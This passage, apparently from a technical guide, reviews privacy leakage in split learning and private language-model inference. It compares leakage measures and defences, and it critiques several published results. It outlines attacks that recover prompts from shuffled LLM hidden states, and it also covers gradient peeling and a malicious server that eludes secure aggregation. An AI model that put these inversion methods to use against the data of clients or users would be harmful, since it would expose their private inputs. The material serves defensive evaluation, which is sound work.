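| Normal, variance 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 4.32 bits |
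| Normal, variance 1 | None | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| Normal, variance 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.03 bits |
| Either 0 or 10, equally likely | 1 | 25 | Almost 0 | 1.00 bit |

As the noise shrinks, the Fisher information grows without limit and the bound falls to zero. With no noise, the attacker divides $z$ by two and recovers $x$ exactly. A cut-layer activation normally has no noise, so a bound that relies on noise guarantees nothing about it.

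The last two rows show why a guarantee has to state the attacker's prior. In the fourth row, the attacker's error is tiny, but it was almost as small before the message arrived. In the fifth, the attacker knows only two values are possible, and a guarantee that the error is at least 0.20 would be false. Text resembles the fifth row because every token comes from a fixed list. SIPIT's noise margin likewise depends on the gaps between candidates.

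### Distance correlation, mutual information and conditional entropy

Distance correlation measures whether inputs that are far apart have activations that are far apart. For $n$ examples, let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$, and $b_{ij}$ the distance between their activations. Subtract each row's mean and each column's mean, add back the overall mean, and call the results $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$. Then

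$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2 \, \sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

The value is 1 if the activations are a rotated or rescaled copy of the inputs and, with enough data, near 0 if the two are independent. It is about 0.86 in the first row of the table. NoPeek (Vepakomma et al.) uses it as the training penalty because it is quick to compute.

An attacker may be able to recover the input even when the distance correlation is low. For example, if a lookup table replaces each of 1,000 customer numbers with another at random, the distance correlation is close to zero, but anyone with the table can recover every number. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) objects that nobody has connected distance correlation to a concrete definition of privacy.

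Mutual information would catch the lookup table. It is defined as

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}\right],$$

and it is zero only if $X$ and $Z$ are independent. But it counts all bits equally. In the table, the attacker who learns 1.00 bit ends up knowing $x$ for certain, while the attacker who learns 1.16 bits still makes errors. One bit is also enough to disclose whether a patient has HIV.

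Estimating mutual information for images or text is hard too, and a poor estimate can be as misleading as a poor attack. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* uses an approximate distribution $q$ of the prompt $x$ given the activation $A$, and states that for any $q$,

$$I(A;x) \le \mathbb{E}_{p(A,x)}[\log q(x \mid A)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(A)p(x)}[\log q(x \mid A)].$$

The inequality can't hold for every $q$. If $q$ ignores $A$, the two terms are equal and the "upper bound" is zero, however much the activation leaks. The inequality does hold when $q$ is the true distribution, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well the network learned that distribution.

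Conditional entropy, $h(X \mid Z) = h(X) - I(X;Z)$, is the uncertainty about the input that remains after the attacker has seen the message. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, prove that for an input of $d$ numbers, the mean squared error per number satisfies

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\left(\frac{2\,h(X \mid Z)}{d}\right),$$

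with entropy measured using natural logarithms. The result covers every attack, including one by somebody who knows the client's layers and the full distribution of inputs. In the first row of the table, it gives exactly 0.20.

Nobody knows $h(X)$ for real images, so Xia and colleagues replace it with a chosen constant. They estimate the mutual information by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the activations, a method that requires added noise. Because of the constant, the resulting number can rank systems with the same kind of input but doesn't guarantee a particular error. On CIFAR-10, the ranking closely followed a trained decoder's error. However, they got the range of systems by varying the noise, and more noise should raise both their number and the decoder's error anyway.

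The bound can also be uselessly low. If one corner pixel is exactly black in every X-ray, its entropy is minus infinity, and the bound for the whole image is zero even if the message reveals nothing.

### Fisher-information bounds for neural networks

Fisher information avoids the need to estimate entropy. If the client adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its activation, the Fisher information is a matrix,

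$$F(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,J_f(x)^\top J_f(x),$$

where $J_f$ records how much each number in the activation changes with each pixel. Maeng and colleagues average the diagonal of $F$ to get a single number, dFIL (diagonal Fisher information leakage). An unbiased attacker's error is at least $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$. For other attackers, they use the van Trees inequality and estimate the prior from data. Both bounds need smooth functions, so the client has to replace ReLU and max pooling.

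The prior matters a lot in practice. Maeng and colleagues suggest that values of $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ between 10 and 100 are relatively safe for images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an unbiased attacker would then have an error of at least 10, whereas always guessing grey gives an error of about 0.06. The unbiased bound is of little use at this level because any sensible attacker would use a biased estimate.

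Their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 bear this out. A trained decoder beat the unbiased bound but not the bound with a prior. They had added noise with standard deviation 0.25 to the images themselves to make the image distribution smooth enough to estimate. When they reduced that noise to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the decoder beat the bound with a prior too. They suspect that their estimate of the prior failed, which would understate what the attacker knew.

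The Hwang, Li and Maeng paper improves these bounds by looking at each direction in the input separately. Add a second private number to the example, also standard normal, which the client never sends. The attacker's error is 0.20 on the first number and 1 on the second, or 0.60 on average. The older bound adds up all the information before dividing, which gives $2/(4+2) = 0.33$. The new one divides first and then averages:

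$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{4+1} + \frac{1}{0+1}\right) = 0.60.$$

This also gives a bound for some noiseless activations. If the client sends $2x_1$ without noise, the attacker recovers $x_1$ exactly but still knows nothing about $x_2$, so the average error can't fall below 0.50. For the bound to hold, the client's layers must discard the same directions for every input. If they discard different details of different images, the bound is zero. The bound is therefore unlikely to help with an early convolutional layer that outputs sixteen numbers for every pixel.

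Which directions count as discarded depends on a chosen cut-off. Few have a strength of exactly zero in a numerical estimate, so Hwang and colleagues count a direction as discarded if its strength is below 0.0001 of the strongest one. When the cut-off was 0.01, some attacks did better than the bound allowed. The bound always held with a cut-off of zero, but it was very loose. Without noise, even a faint direction is recoverable in principle, so the tighter bounds are well-tested estimates and not guarantees.

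The new bounds held against every attack Hwang and colleagues tried at the 0.0001 setting, but were often loose for deep, trained networks. Either the bounds don't account for some of the protection that depth gives, or the attacks were too weak. They also derived a bound on LPIPS, which was looser still. For comparing image encoders, they suggest the logarithm of the ratio between the bound with no message and the bound with one. In the first example, this is $\ln(1/0.20) = 1.61$, and 0 would mean no leak. CIFAR-10 reconstructions showed little below 0.01, but some MNIST digits were still readable at 0.005, so no single value is safe for all data.

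### FSInfo

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, combine the two approaches. Their measure, FSInfo, uses Fisher information to approximate an entropy. They define leakage as the attacker's certainty, $-h(\hat{X} \mid X)$, where $\hat{X}$ is the reconstruction, and calculate it as follows:

1. Treat the activation as if it carried Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and compute $F(x)$.
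2. Assume that the strongest attacker is unbiased and reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, so that the reconstructions of $x$ have covariance $F(x)^{-1}$.
3. Assume that these reconstructions follow a Gaussian distribution, whose entropy has a simple formula.
4. Average over the inputs, divide by the number of input values $d$, and reverse the sign.

The result is

$$\mathrm{FSInfo} = -\frac{1}{2d}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[d\log(2\pi e) - \log\det F(x)\big].$$

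A higher FSInfo means more leakage. In the worked example, $F = 4$ and FSInfo is about −0.73. Deng and colleagues save time on images by keeping only the diagonal of $F$ and shrinking the input with average pooling.

They compared FSInfo with how well a trained decoder could reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from three classifiers, VGG-5, VGG-9 and ResNet-18, cut at several depths. As FSInfo fell, the reconstructions generally became less clear. On VGG-5 and ResNet-18, changes in FSInfo had a correlation of 0.99 with changes in the attacker's error, a stronger correlation than for distance correlation, mutual information or $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$. FSInfo and reconstruction quality both fell as they added noise and rose when they made the network wider.

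The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from only four cuts per network and one kind of attack. On VGG-9, SSIM moved in the wrong direction over part of the range. Deng and colleagues suggest that the attacker failed to use all the leaked information. That may be so, but if we blame the attack whenever its results disagree with FSInfo, the comparison can't show that FSInfo is wrong.

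FSInfo's assumptions also cause problems. Step 2 excludes biased attackers. Without that exclusion, an attacker who always answers with the same grey picture would count as an enormous leak, because the answer never varies. But the trained decoder in the tests is also biased, so the exclusion covers it too. Keeping only the diagonal overstates leakage when pixels are mixed together. For example, if a client sends only the average of four pixels, FSInfo treats each pixel as if the client had measured it separately.

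If the tester assumes the noise in step 1 but doesn't actually add it, FSInfo also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 and dividing the server's first weights by 10 raises FSInfo by 2.3, even though the model makes the same predictions and leaks the same images. Comparing two cuts is therefore more reliable if the tester first rescales their activations to the same size. FSInfo is useful for choosing which cuts to attack first, but a low value doesn't establish that a cut is safe.

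### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a change in the private data can affect the message. A noisy procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every set of possible messages $S$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values mean stronger protection. What the guarantee covers depends on which inputs count as neighbours.

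When a whole dataset is protected, neighbours are datasets that differ in one record. A hospital's noisy update would then be almost as likely if any one patient's record had been different. This suits federated learning, where an update combines many patients. It doesn't hide facts about the group, such as how common pneumonia is at the hospital, and it protects against the server only if noise is added before the server reads the update. In split learning, the server receives a separate activation for each patient, which a guarantee about the finished model doesn't cover.

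For differential privacy to protect each single input, any two inputs must count as neighbours. A healthy X-ray and one with pneumonia must then produce nearly indistinguishable messages, so the server can't reliably use them for diagnosis. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and equal numbers of both, neither an attacker nor the server's own classifier can correctly classify more than $e/(1+e) = 73\%$ of X-rays from one message each. Allowing 95% accuracy requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2.9. Metric privacy lets the permitted difference between messages grow with the distance between inputs, so its $\varepsilon$ isn't comparable with that of ordinary differential privacy.

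The guarantee also limits reconstruction. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proves that when $\delta = 0$, no attack succeeds with probability above $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa$ is the baseline chance of success. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) describes $\kappa$ as the success rate of an attacker who always gives the same answer. For $\kappa = 0.001$, the limit is 0.0027 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but at $\varepsilon = 7$ it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

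This baseline can be far too high. If 90% of patients have no allergies, $\kappa$ is 0.9, and an attacker who discovers one patient's rare allergy hasn't exceeded the limit. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) raises this objection and calculates the baseline for each attack instead.

Two systems with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can also differ in how well they resist reconstruction. Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, compared Gaussian noise on gradients with noise that changes only their direction. At equivalent settings, the directional noise protected better against reconstruction, while the Gaussian noise gave better accuracy. They recommend Bayes' capacity, which for a list of possible messages $y$ is

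$$C = \sum_y \max_x \Pr[M(x) = y].$$

This is the largest factor by which the message can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. If the message is a yes or no that is correct 75% of the time, $C$ is $0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5$, and an attacker's chance can rise from 50% to 75%. This limit holds for every prior, but the resulting chance still depends on the initial chance.

### Which measure for which decision

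A client that sends noiseless activations from an early layer usually has to rely on attacks to estimate leakage, because the bounds are zero or don't apply. The measures are more useful for the other decisions in this table.

| Decision | Measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a message | The best attack's score above the baseline | One success is enough; failure doesn't clear the message |
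| Choose which cuts to attack first | FSInfo | Activations on the same scale |
| Set the noise for a numerical input, such as blood pressure | Fisher-information bound with a prior | The client really adds the noise, and the prior is realistic |
| Judge a noiseless layer that compresses its input | Hwang and colleagues' noiseless bound | The layer discards the same directions for every input |
| Protect words, diagnoses or other secrets from a fixed list | Success rate for each secret, or Bayes' capacity | The baseline reflects how common each secret is |
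| Release an update computed from many people | Dataset-level differential privacy | The noise goes in before the attacker sees the update |

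## Protect the messages that must leave

When a message fails its tests but the system can't work without it, the client can remove some of the information, add noise, scramble the message, or hide it with cryptography or special hardware. With the first three, the server still receives numbers it can study, so the protection lasts only until somebody finds a good enough attack. Cryptography can make the message unreadable, but it usually takes far more computation or communication, and the client still has to trust someone.

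### Removing information

NoPeek adds the distance correlation between inputs and activations to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{dCor}(x, z) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to privacy and less to accuracy. The penalty is meant to make trained decoders fail, but a low distance correlation doesn't rule out recovery, as the lookup-table example showed. NoPeek is also weak against a malicious server. The client trains its layers on both the penalty and a loss that the server controls, so a server that hijacks the training can give its forged loss more weight.

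ResSFL, which Li, Rakin and colleagues presented in 2022, trains the client's layers against an actual attack. A decoder learns to reconstruct images from the activations, while the client's layers learn to classify the images and make the decoder fail:

$$\min_{f_c,\, f_s} \; \Big[\, \ell\big(f_s(f_c(x)), y\big) \;-\; \lambda \min_{D}\, \lVert D(f_c(x)) - x \rVert^2 \Big]$$

This takes a lot of computation, so someone with a powerful computer does most of it beforehand, and clients start from the resulting layers. Starting from these layers also protects clients in the first rounds of training, when random layers would expose their inputs. On CIFAR-100, the attacker's error rose from 0.005 to 0.050, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point to 67.5%. Guessing a plain grey rectangle would give an error of about 0.07, so the attacker still learned something from the activations. The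 client's layers are also trained against one kind of decoder, and a different kind might reconstruct the inputs more accurately.

LightSplit removes information with a fixed projection and needs no decoder. The server draws a random $d \times k$ matrix $R$ whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and sends it to every client. With $k$ much smaller than $d$, the client sends

$$\tilde{z} = R^\top z,$$

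which has $k$ numbers instead of $d$. The server computes $R\tilde{z}$ to get back to $d$ numbers, but everything perpendicular to the columns of $R$ is gone. The client also trains its layers to pull activations of the same class together, which the designers call compaction. They tested a U-shaped split of an image classifier with a server that follows the protocol. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with activations an eighth of their original size. LPIPS is higher when the reconstruction looks less like the original.

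| Protection | SDAR: squared error | SDAR: SSIM | FORA: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0076 | 0.83 | 0.467 |
| Learned compression | 0.0185 | 0.68 | 0.383 |
| LightSplit without compaction | 0.0163 | 0.52 | 0.628 |
| LightSplit, weak compaction | 0.0263 | 0.37 | 0.645 |
| LightSplit, stronger compaction | 0.0191 | 0.53 | 0.652 |

LightSplit weakened both attacks, but SDAR still worked fairly well. Guessing a grey rectangle gives an error of 0.064. SDAR's error was 88% lower than that without a defence and 59% to 75% lower with LightSplit. Random projections approximately preserve the distances between activations, so the server can still classify the images. VENOM, the attack that copies a client's layers, exploits those same distances.

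The result for the third attack, UnSplit, is less informative. Its error on the digit pixels rose by 27% on MNIST, but every reconstruction was completely black, and the error was identical to the last bit at every compression level, at every compaction strength and with five other random projections. UnSplit had apparently stopped working, so its error measures how far a black image is from a digit and doesn't show how much information LightSplit removed.

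Without compaction, accuracy fell by 3.2% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and by 5.0% to 13.7% on CIFAR-100, relative to the unprotected model. The drop was much larger when each client had its own first layers. With the stronger compaction, one such system lost nearly half its accuracy. With LightSplit, a training run for five clients sent 19.1 GB instead of 152.6 GB. *LightSplit* excludes label leakage and malicious servers from its threat model and offers no formal guarantee.

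Deng, Lu and Duan (2026), in *InfoDecom*, combine removal with noise. Their argument is that most of the noise in other defences goes into hiding detail the server doesn't need. InfoDecom protects images in split inference in three steps:

1. The client divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, as JPEG compression does. It deletes the strongest low-frequency ones, which carry most of what people see, and keeps 54 by default.
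2. During training, a penalty pulls the activations of randomly paired images together, so that they are harder to tell apart.
3. The client adds Gaussian noise, with the amount calculated from a target value of FSInfo.

The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with only the first convolutional layer on the client and a trained decoder as the attacker. They also tested the effect of removing one step at a time.

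| Version | Accuracy | Attacker's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| Without deleting frequencies | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| Without pulling activations together | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| Without noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

Deleting frequencies raised accuracy by more than ten points because the client then needed less noise to reach the same FSInfo, which supports the argument about wasted noise. But the noise hardly affected the attacker, whose error was only 2% lower without it. Pixel values here run from −1 to 1, so a grey rectangle has an error of about 0.25. Against the full defence, the attacker achieved roughly two thirds of the possible improvement over that baseline. Keeping only 41 coefficients raised the attacker's error to 0.150 and lowered accuracy to 69.1%. With 32, the error was 0.234, but accuracy fell to 36.5%.

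Deng, Lu and Duan describe InfoDecom's noise as a theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee relies on FSInfo's assumption that the attacker is unbiased, and a trained decoder is biased. In their tests, InfoDecom balanced accuracy and reconstruction error better than NoPeek and three other defences.

### Adding noise

Noise can provide a real guarantee if there is enough of it. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Cooperative Split Learning*, propose a system called CliCooper, in which a client with data but little computing power hires several others to train the later layers. These trainers follow the protocol but may try to learn the data. The client scales down each activation $z$ until its absolute values add up to at most $S$. Any two activations then differ by at most $2S$ in total, so the client can obtain differential privacy for each image by sending

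$$z + \mathrm{Laplace}\!\left(0,\ \frac{2S}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

with independent noise on every number. It computes the noisy activations once, before training, and reuses them in every pass. The trainers therefore can't average away the noise by collecting a new version each time. The client also divides each true class into several invented ones and keeps the mapping secret.

The first four columns below give SSIM for reconstructions by UnSplit. The last two give a limit on classifier accuracy that follows from the definition of differential privacy. With $c$ equally common classes, no classifier can correctly classify a single noisy activation with probability greater than $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon + c - 1)$.

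| Dataset | No noise | $\varepsilon = 10$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ | Accuracy limit, $\varepsilon = 5$ | Accuracy limit, $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 94% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 60% | 7% |

Deng, Jiang and colleagues started from accuracies of 88% to 92% on CIFAR-10 and 71% to 72% on CIFAR-100. They report that accuracy fell by at most 3% even at $\varepsilon = 2$, and sometimes rose by about 1% at $\varepsilon = 10$. The results at $\varepsilon = 2$ would be impossible if the test images carried the stated noise. One explanation is that only the training activations were noisy. A network can learn from 50,000 noisy examples and then classify clean ones well, but in that case a client who uses the trained model would be sending unprotected activations.

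The noise may also have been weaker than the formula requires. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, their average size is at most $S/4096$, while the noise on each has scale $S$ at $\varepsilon = 2$. Even at $\varepsilon = 10$, the noise would be about 800 times the average signal, which seems far too much for the reconstructions to show blurred but visible outlines.

The privacy results have a second weakness. Even without noise, UnSplit reconstructed CIFAR-10 images poorly, with an SSIM of 0.50, and the researchers did not adapt it to the noise. A decoder trained on noisy activations would learn to remove some of the noise. The invented classes also protected text less well than images. The researchers tried three clustering algorithms on activations from a small language model that sorted news stories by topic. At $\varepsilon = 2$, two of the three still recovered 83% and 92% of the true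 classes exactly.

*Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) adds noise to the images and then averages activations over groups of at least three clients. In theory, a server that sees only the average can't tell which client contributed what. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the SSIM of the reconstructions fell from 0.949 to 0.547, while final accuracy fell by about 2% to 2.5%. Averaging alone reduced SSIM to 0.752, and noise alone, at twice the standard deviation, reduced it only to 0.922.

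In this design, a server computes the average, so it receives every client's separate activation and the clients have to trust it. The paper's equations average the activations, but its pseudocode passes each client's own activation through layers that the group shares, which would not give the protection of averaging. Even a correct average fails to protect a client's activation if the attacker controls the other members of the group. If the average of three activations is $m$ and the attacker supplied $a$ and $b$, the third is $3m - a - b$.

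The noise in this method is too weak to provide much differential privacy. Zaland and colleagues give a formula for $\varepsilon$ but no value. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with values between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ in the thousands. They also define the attacker's decoder as trained on activations without noise or averaging, so it was never trained on the kind of message it had to invert.

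Tests by Dong and colleagues suggest that, in language models, noise added to hidden states stops a trained inverter only when the noise is strong enough to damage the model.

### Shuffling hidden states

Scrambling is attractive because it can leave the model's answers unchanged. Suppose the client reorders the numbers in a vector $x$ with a secret permutation matrix $\pi$, and the server holds weights with their rows reordered to match. The server computes

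$$(x\pi)(\pi^\top W) = xW,$$

which is the correct result. A Llama-3.1-8B hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and there are about $10^{13{,}000}$ ways to order them, so the server can't try them all.

Three schemes for private use of language models relied on this. *PermLLM* (2024) splits most of the computation between parties using secret sharing, which gives each party only random-looking pieces of the numbers. Some steps, such as the softmax, are very slow under secret sharing, so one party computes those steps directly on the real values, which it receives in shuffled order. PermLLM shuffles the numbers within each token's vector, then shuffles the tokens. It generates a token in three seconds with a six-billion-parameter model. STIP gives the server shuffled weights and shuffled inputs, and Centaur adds secret sharing to STIP for the parts of attention where the shuffles would cancel out.

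Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, broke all three. Their attack, like SIPIT, tests candidate tokens from left to right using the model's weights. It deals with each kind of shuffling as follows:

- **Shuffled numbers.** The attacker sorts both vectors before comparing them. If the true state is $(0.3, -1.2, 0.8)$ and the server receives $(0.8, 0.3, -1.2)$, both become $(-1.2, 0.3, 0.8)$.
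- **Shuffled tokens.** Only one hidden state depends on a single token, so the attacker compares each candidate for the first token with every state and removes the one that matches. Exactly one remaining state depends on that token and one more, and so on to the end.

The number of possible orders doesn't matter, because the attacker doesn't need to find the permutation. The two methods also work together. Thomas and colleagues shuffled both numbers and tokens for 1,000 web passages of up to 50 tokens and attacked six layers. They recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of the passages exactly from Gemma-2-2B and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama-3.1-8B. Using a language model to predict likely next tokens cut the average number of candidates to about 100 per position. Without shuffling, recovering a 50-token passage took about two minutes.

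STIP and Centaur hide the table of token embeddings from the server, but this doesn't help much. Many models reuse that table, transposed, as their output layer, and the server has a shuffled copy of that layer. In other models, the server can collect embeddings from repeated requests.

STIP and Centaur also argued mathematically, citing a theorem that a randomly mixed and shuffled vector has, on average, a lower distance correlation with the original than a single random weighted sum of the original's numbers does. They assumed that nobody could reconstruct the original from one such sum. But an attacker with a list of candidates only has to tell them apart, and two different vectors almost always have different random sums. The theorem also treats each token separately, while the attack exploits the way each hidden state depends on earlier tokens. PermLLM at least listed its non-standard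 security assumption as a limitation.

Thomas and colleagues then tried to repair the shuffling by changing the hidden states slightly. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B at the layer where each attack worked best. ROUGE-L measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the text the attacker recovered in the right order.

| Change | ROUGE-L, unshuffled | ROUGE-L, numbers and tokens shuffled | Model's score relative to normal |
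|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise on input embeddings, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101% |
| Noise on input embeddings, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Random extra embedding at the start | 0.93 | 0.19 | 103% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 98% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92% |

Without shuffling, noise that ruined the model barely affected the attack. With shuffling, a tenth of that noise stopped the attack without measurably harming the model. The researchers called the combination a potential solution but added that a better attack might still defeat it. There is reason to expect one. Shuffling only the tokens also lowered ROUGE-L to 0.07 at $\sigma = 0.01$, although the numbers in each vector stayed in order. The attack commits to one match at a time, so a single early mistake can make the later matches wrong too. An attacker who kept several possible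 matches open might recover. The abstract of the conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), is more pessimistic and describes the attack as effective against various permutation and noise-based defences.

The attack works only if the attacker has the model's weights and the model processes tokens from left to right. It also hasn't broken a shuffle that can move any number to any position in any token's vector. That kind of shuffle works only for steps that process each number separately, so a scheme can't use it for softmax or normalization.

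### Cascade and covariant obfuscation

In *Hidden No More*, Thomas and colleagues propose Cascade, which divides the tokens among several servers. Each server sees the unaltered hidden states of some tokens but never the full set. Ritual, the company behind the research, explains in its post *Cascade* that the input can still be recovered from any rearrangement of the full set, so the scheme has to withhold part of it from each server. The client must trust the servers not to pool what they receive.

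The missing tokens make the search much harder. If a server receives only every fourth hidden state, it has to guess four tokens at once. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that means up to $50{,}257^4$, or about $6 \times 10^{18}$, combinations. But many of these are nonsense, and if a language model narrowed each position to about 100 candidates, as in the original attack, only about $10^8$ combinations would remain, which a determined attacker could search. Wide gaps between a server's tokens are therefore very important.

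Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade resists their own attack and earlier ones, and runs orders of magnitude faster than cryptographic schemes. However, it has no cryptographic guarantee. An organisation that rents all the servers from one cloud company should assume that the company can reassemble the tokens.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) uses a single server and, like STIP, transforms the data and the model's weights together so that the server can compute on disguised inputs. It cites *Hidden No More* and research on cracking substitution ciphers by computer, both of which are relevant to testing such a scheme. If the client always disguises a given token in the same way, the result is a substitution cipher. An attacker who collects many prompts can then look for disguised tokens that occur as often as "the" or "of",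 an attack that testing one prompt at a time would miss.

### Encryption, secret sharing and trusted hardware

Unlike ordinary noise, a cryptographic mask can hide a value completely and still cancel out later. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 100, and the client adds a random number from 0 to 99 to its secret value, 7. If the mask is 58, the server receives 65. Every secret value from 0 to 99 was equally likely to produce 65, so the server learns nothing about the secret value, however good its attack.

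With **homomorphic encryption**, the client doesn't have to trust the server with its data, but it does have to trust the protocol around the encryption. In *Split Ways*, two plaintext gradients revealed the activations without anyone breaking the cipher. Encryption also slowed that system's pass over the heartbeats from about nine seconds to about four hours and lowered accuracy by 2.65 percentage points.

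**Function secret sharing** uses two servers. The client sends its masked activation to both. Each server holds a share of the function, built so that the two results add up to the right answer for the unmasked activation. The servers can recover the activation only if they collude. Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2024) applied this to split learning in *Make Split, not Hijack*. Compared with running the whole network under function secret sharing, their system trained more than seven times faster and used less than half the traffic. Accuracy stayed above 96%, about the same as for unprotected training. They also report that it blocks feature-space hijacking.

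**PrivDFS**, from a 2025 paper of the same name, divides the client's features among several servers without masking them. Each server runs its own part of the model on its share of the features, and the client combines their answers. This avoids slow cryptography. PrivDFS reports the same privacy as a deep split, with up to 100 times less computation on the client and no loss of accuracy. But each share can still leak something, so every share needs its own inversion test, and the client has to trust the servers not to combine their shares.

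**Secure aggregation** suits federated learning, where the server needs only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If client A has 5, client B has 7 and their mask is 40, A sends 45 and B sends −33, and the server gets the correct sum of 12. In practice, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) calculates that 1,024 clients with about a million values each would send 1.73 times as much data as without protection.

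The server still receives the sum. If ten clinics each contribute the gradient of 12 patients from a small fully connected network, the sum is the gradient of a batch of 120, which peeling may be able to separate into individual examples. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2022) describes an attack in which a malicious server sends every client except the victim a model whose gradients are zero for any data, so the sum contains only the victim's gradient. Clients therefore have to trust that enough other participants are honest and check that everyone received the same model.

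**Trusted execution environments** decrypt the message inside protected hardware and process it at close to normal speed. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured an overhead below 7% for most language model queries. The client has to trust the chip's maker, the program that runs inside, and everyone with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (2025) extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems by attaching a device, built for less than $1,000, to a server's memory. A cloud company's own staff could have the access needed to do this.

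| Protection | Whom the client still trusts | A reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever designed the protocol | One training pass took hours instead of seconds |
| Function secret sharing | At least one of two servers | A second server; training seven times faster than with the whole network under secret sharing |
| PrivDFS | The servers not to collude | Several servers; no loss of accuracy |
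| Secure aggregation | Enough other clients, and a server that sends everyone the same model | 1.73 times the upload traffic |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker, the program's authors and anyone near the machine | Less than 7% for most language model queries |

Cryptography alone is usually still too slow for large language models. Thomas and colleagues estimate that secure multi-party computation is thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, which is why designers turned to shuffling.

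### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence should work even if the attacker knows everything about it except the secret keys. A tester should therefore train new attacks on protected messages, with the same noise, compression or averaging that clients will use. A client can easily do this by protecting as many of its own images as it likes and training a decoder on the results. The test attacker should also have any fixed public matrix the defence uses and, if a client sends the same input several times, all the copies.

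The studies differ a lot in how far they went.

| Defence | Attack in the designers' tests | Did the attacker adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| NoPeek | Decoder trained on protected activations | Yes, but the server followed the protocol |
| ResSFL | Decoder trained on protected activations | Yes |
| LightSplit | SDAR, FORA and UnSplit | Partly: the attacker used the known projection, then ran each attack unchanged |
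| InfoDecom | Trained decoder | Partly: the threat model allows a copy of the client's layers, but the test used one kind of attack |
| CliCooper | UnSplit and clustering | No |
| Noise and group averaging | Decoder trained on clean activations | No |
| PermLLM, STIP and Centaur | Security argued from the number of permutations | No, until Thomas and colleagues did it |
| Cascade | A generalized version of the designers' own attack, and trained attacks | Yes, for servers that don't collude |
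| PrivDFS | Image generators and adaptive attacks | Yes, for servers that don't collude |

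## Choose the cut and decide what stays on the device

A client with a fast enough processor can avoid every leak at the cut by running the whole network itself. Most clients split a network because they can't do that, so choosing a cut means finding out how much protection the device's hardware allows. Deng and colleagues number the possible cuts in a network of $L$ layers from 1 to $L$, where cut $L$ leaves every layer on the client. Running everything locally is therefore one of the options to compare, and it is sometimes the best one.

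### Measure every candidate cut

1. Before any testing, set a leakage limit for each secret in the threat model, and limits for accuracy, device computation and traffic.
2. Measure all four at every candidate cut.
3. Discard the cuts that exceed a leakage limit.
4. Discard the cuts that the device or network can't handle, and those that make the model too inaccurate.
5. Take the cheapest cut that remains.

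The leakage figure for a cut should be the upper end of the confidence interval for the best score any attack achieved there. The leakage limit has to be set before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen them will be tempted to set it just above the figure for the cut they already wanted.

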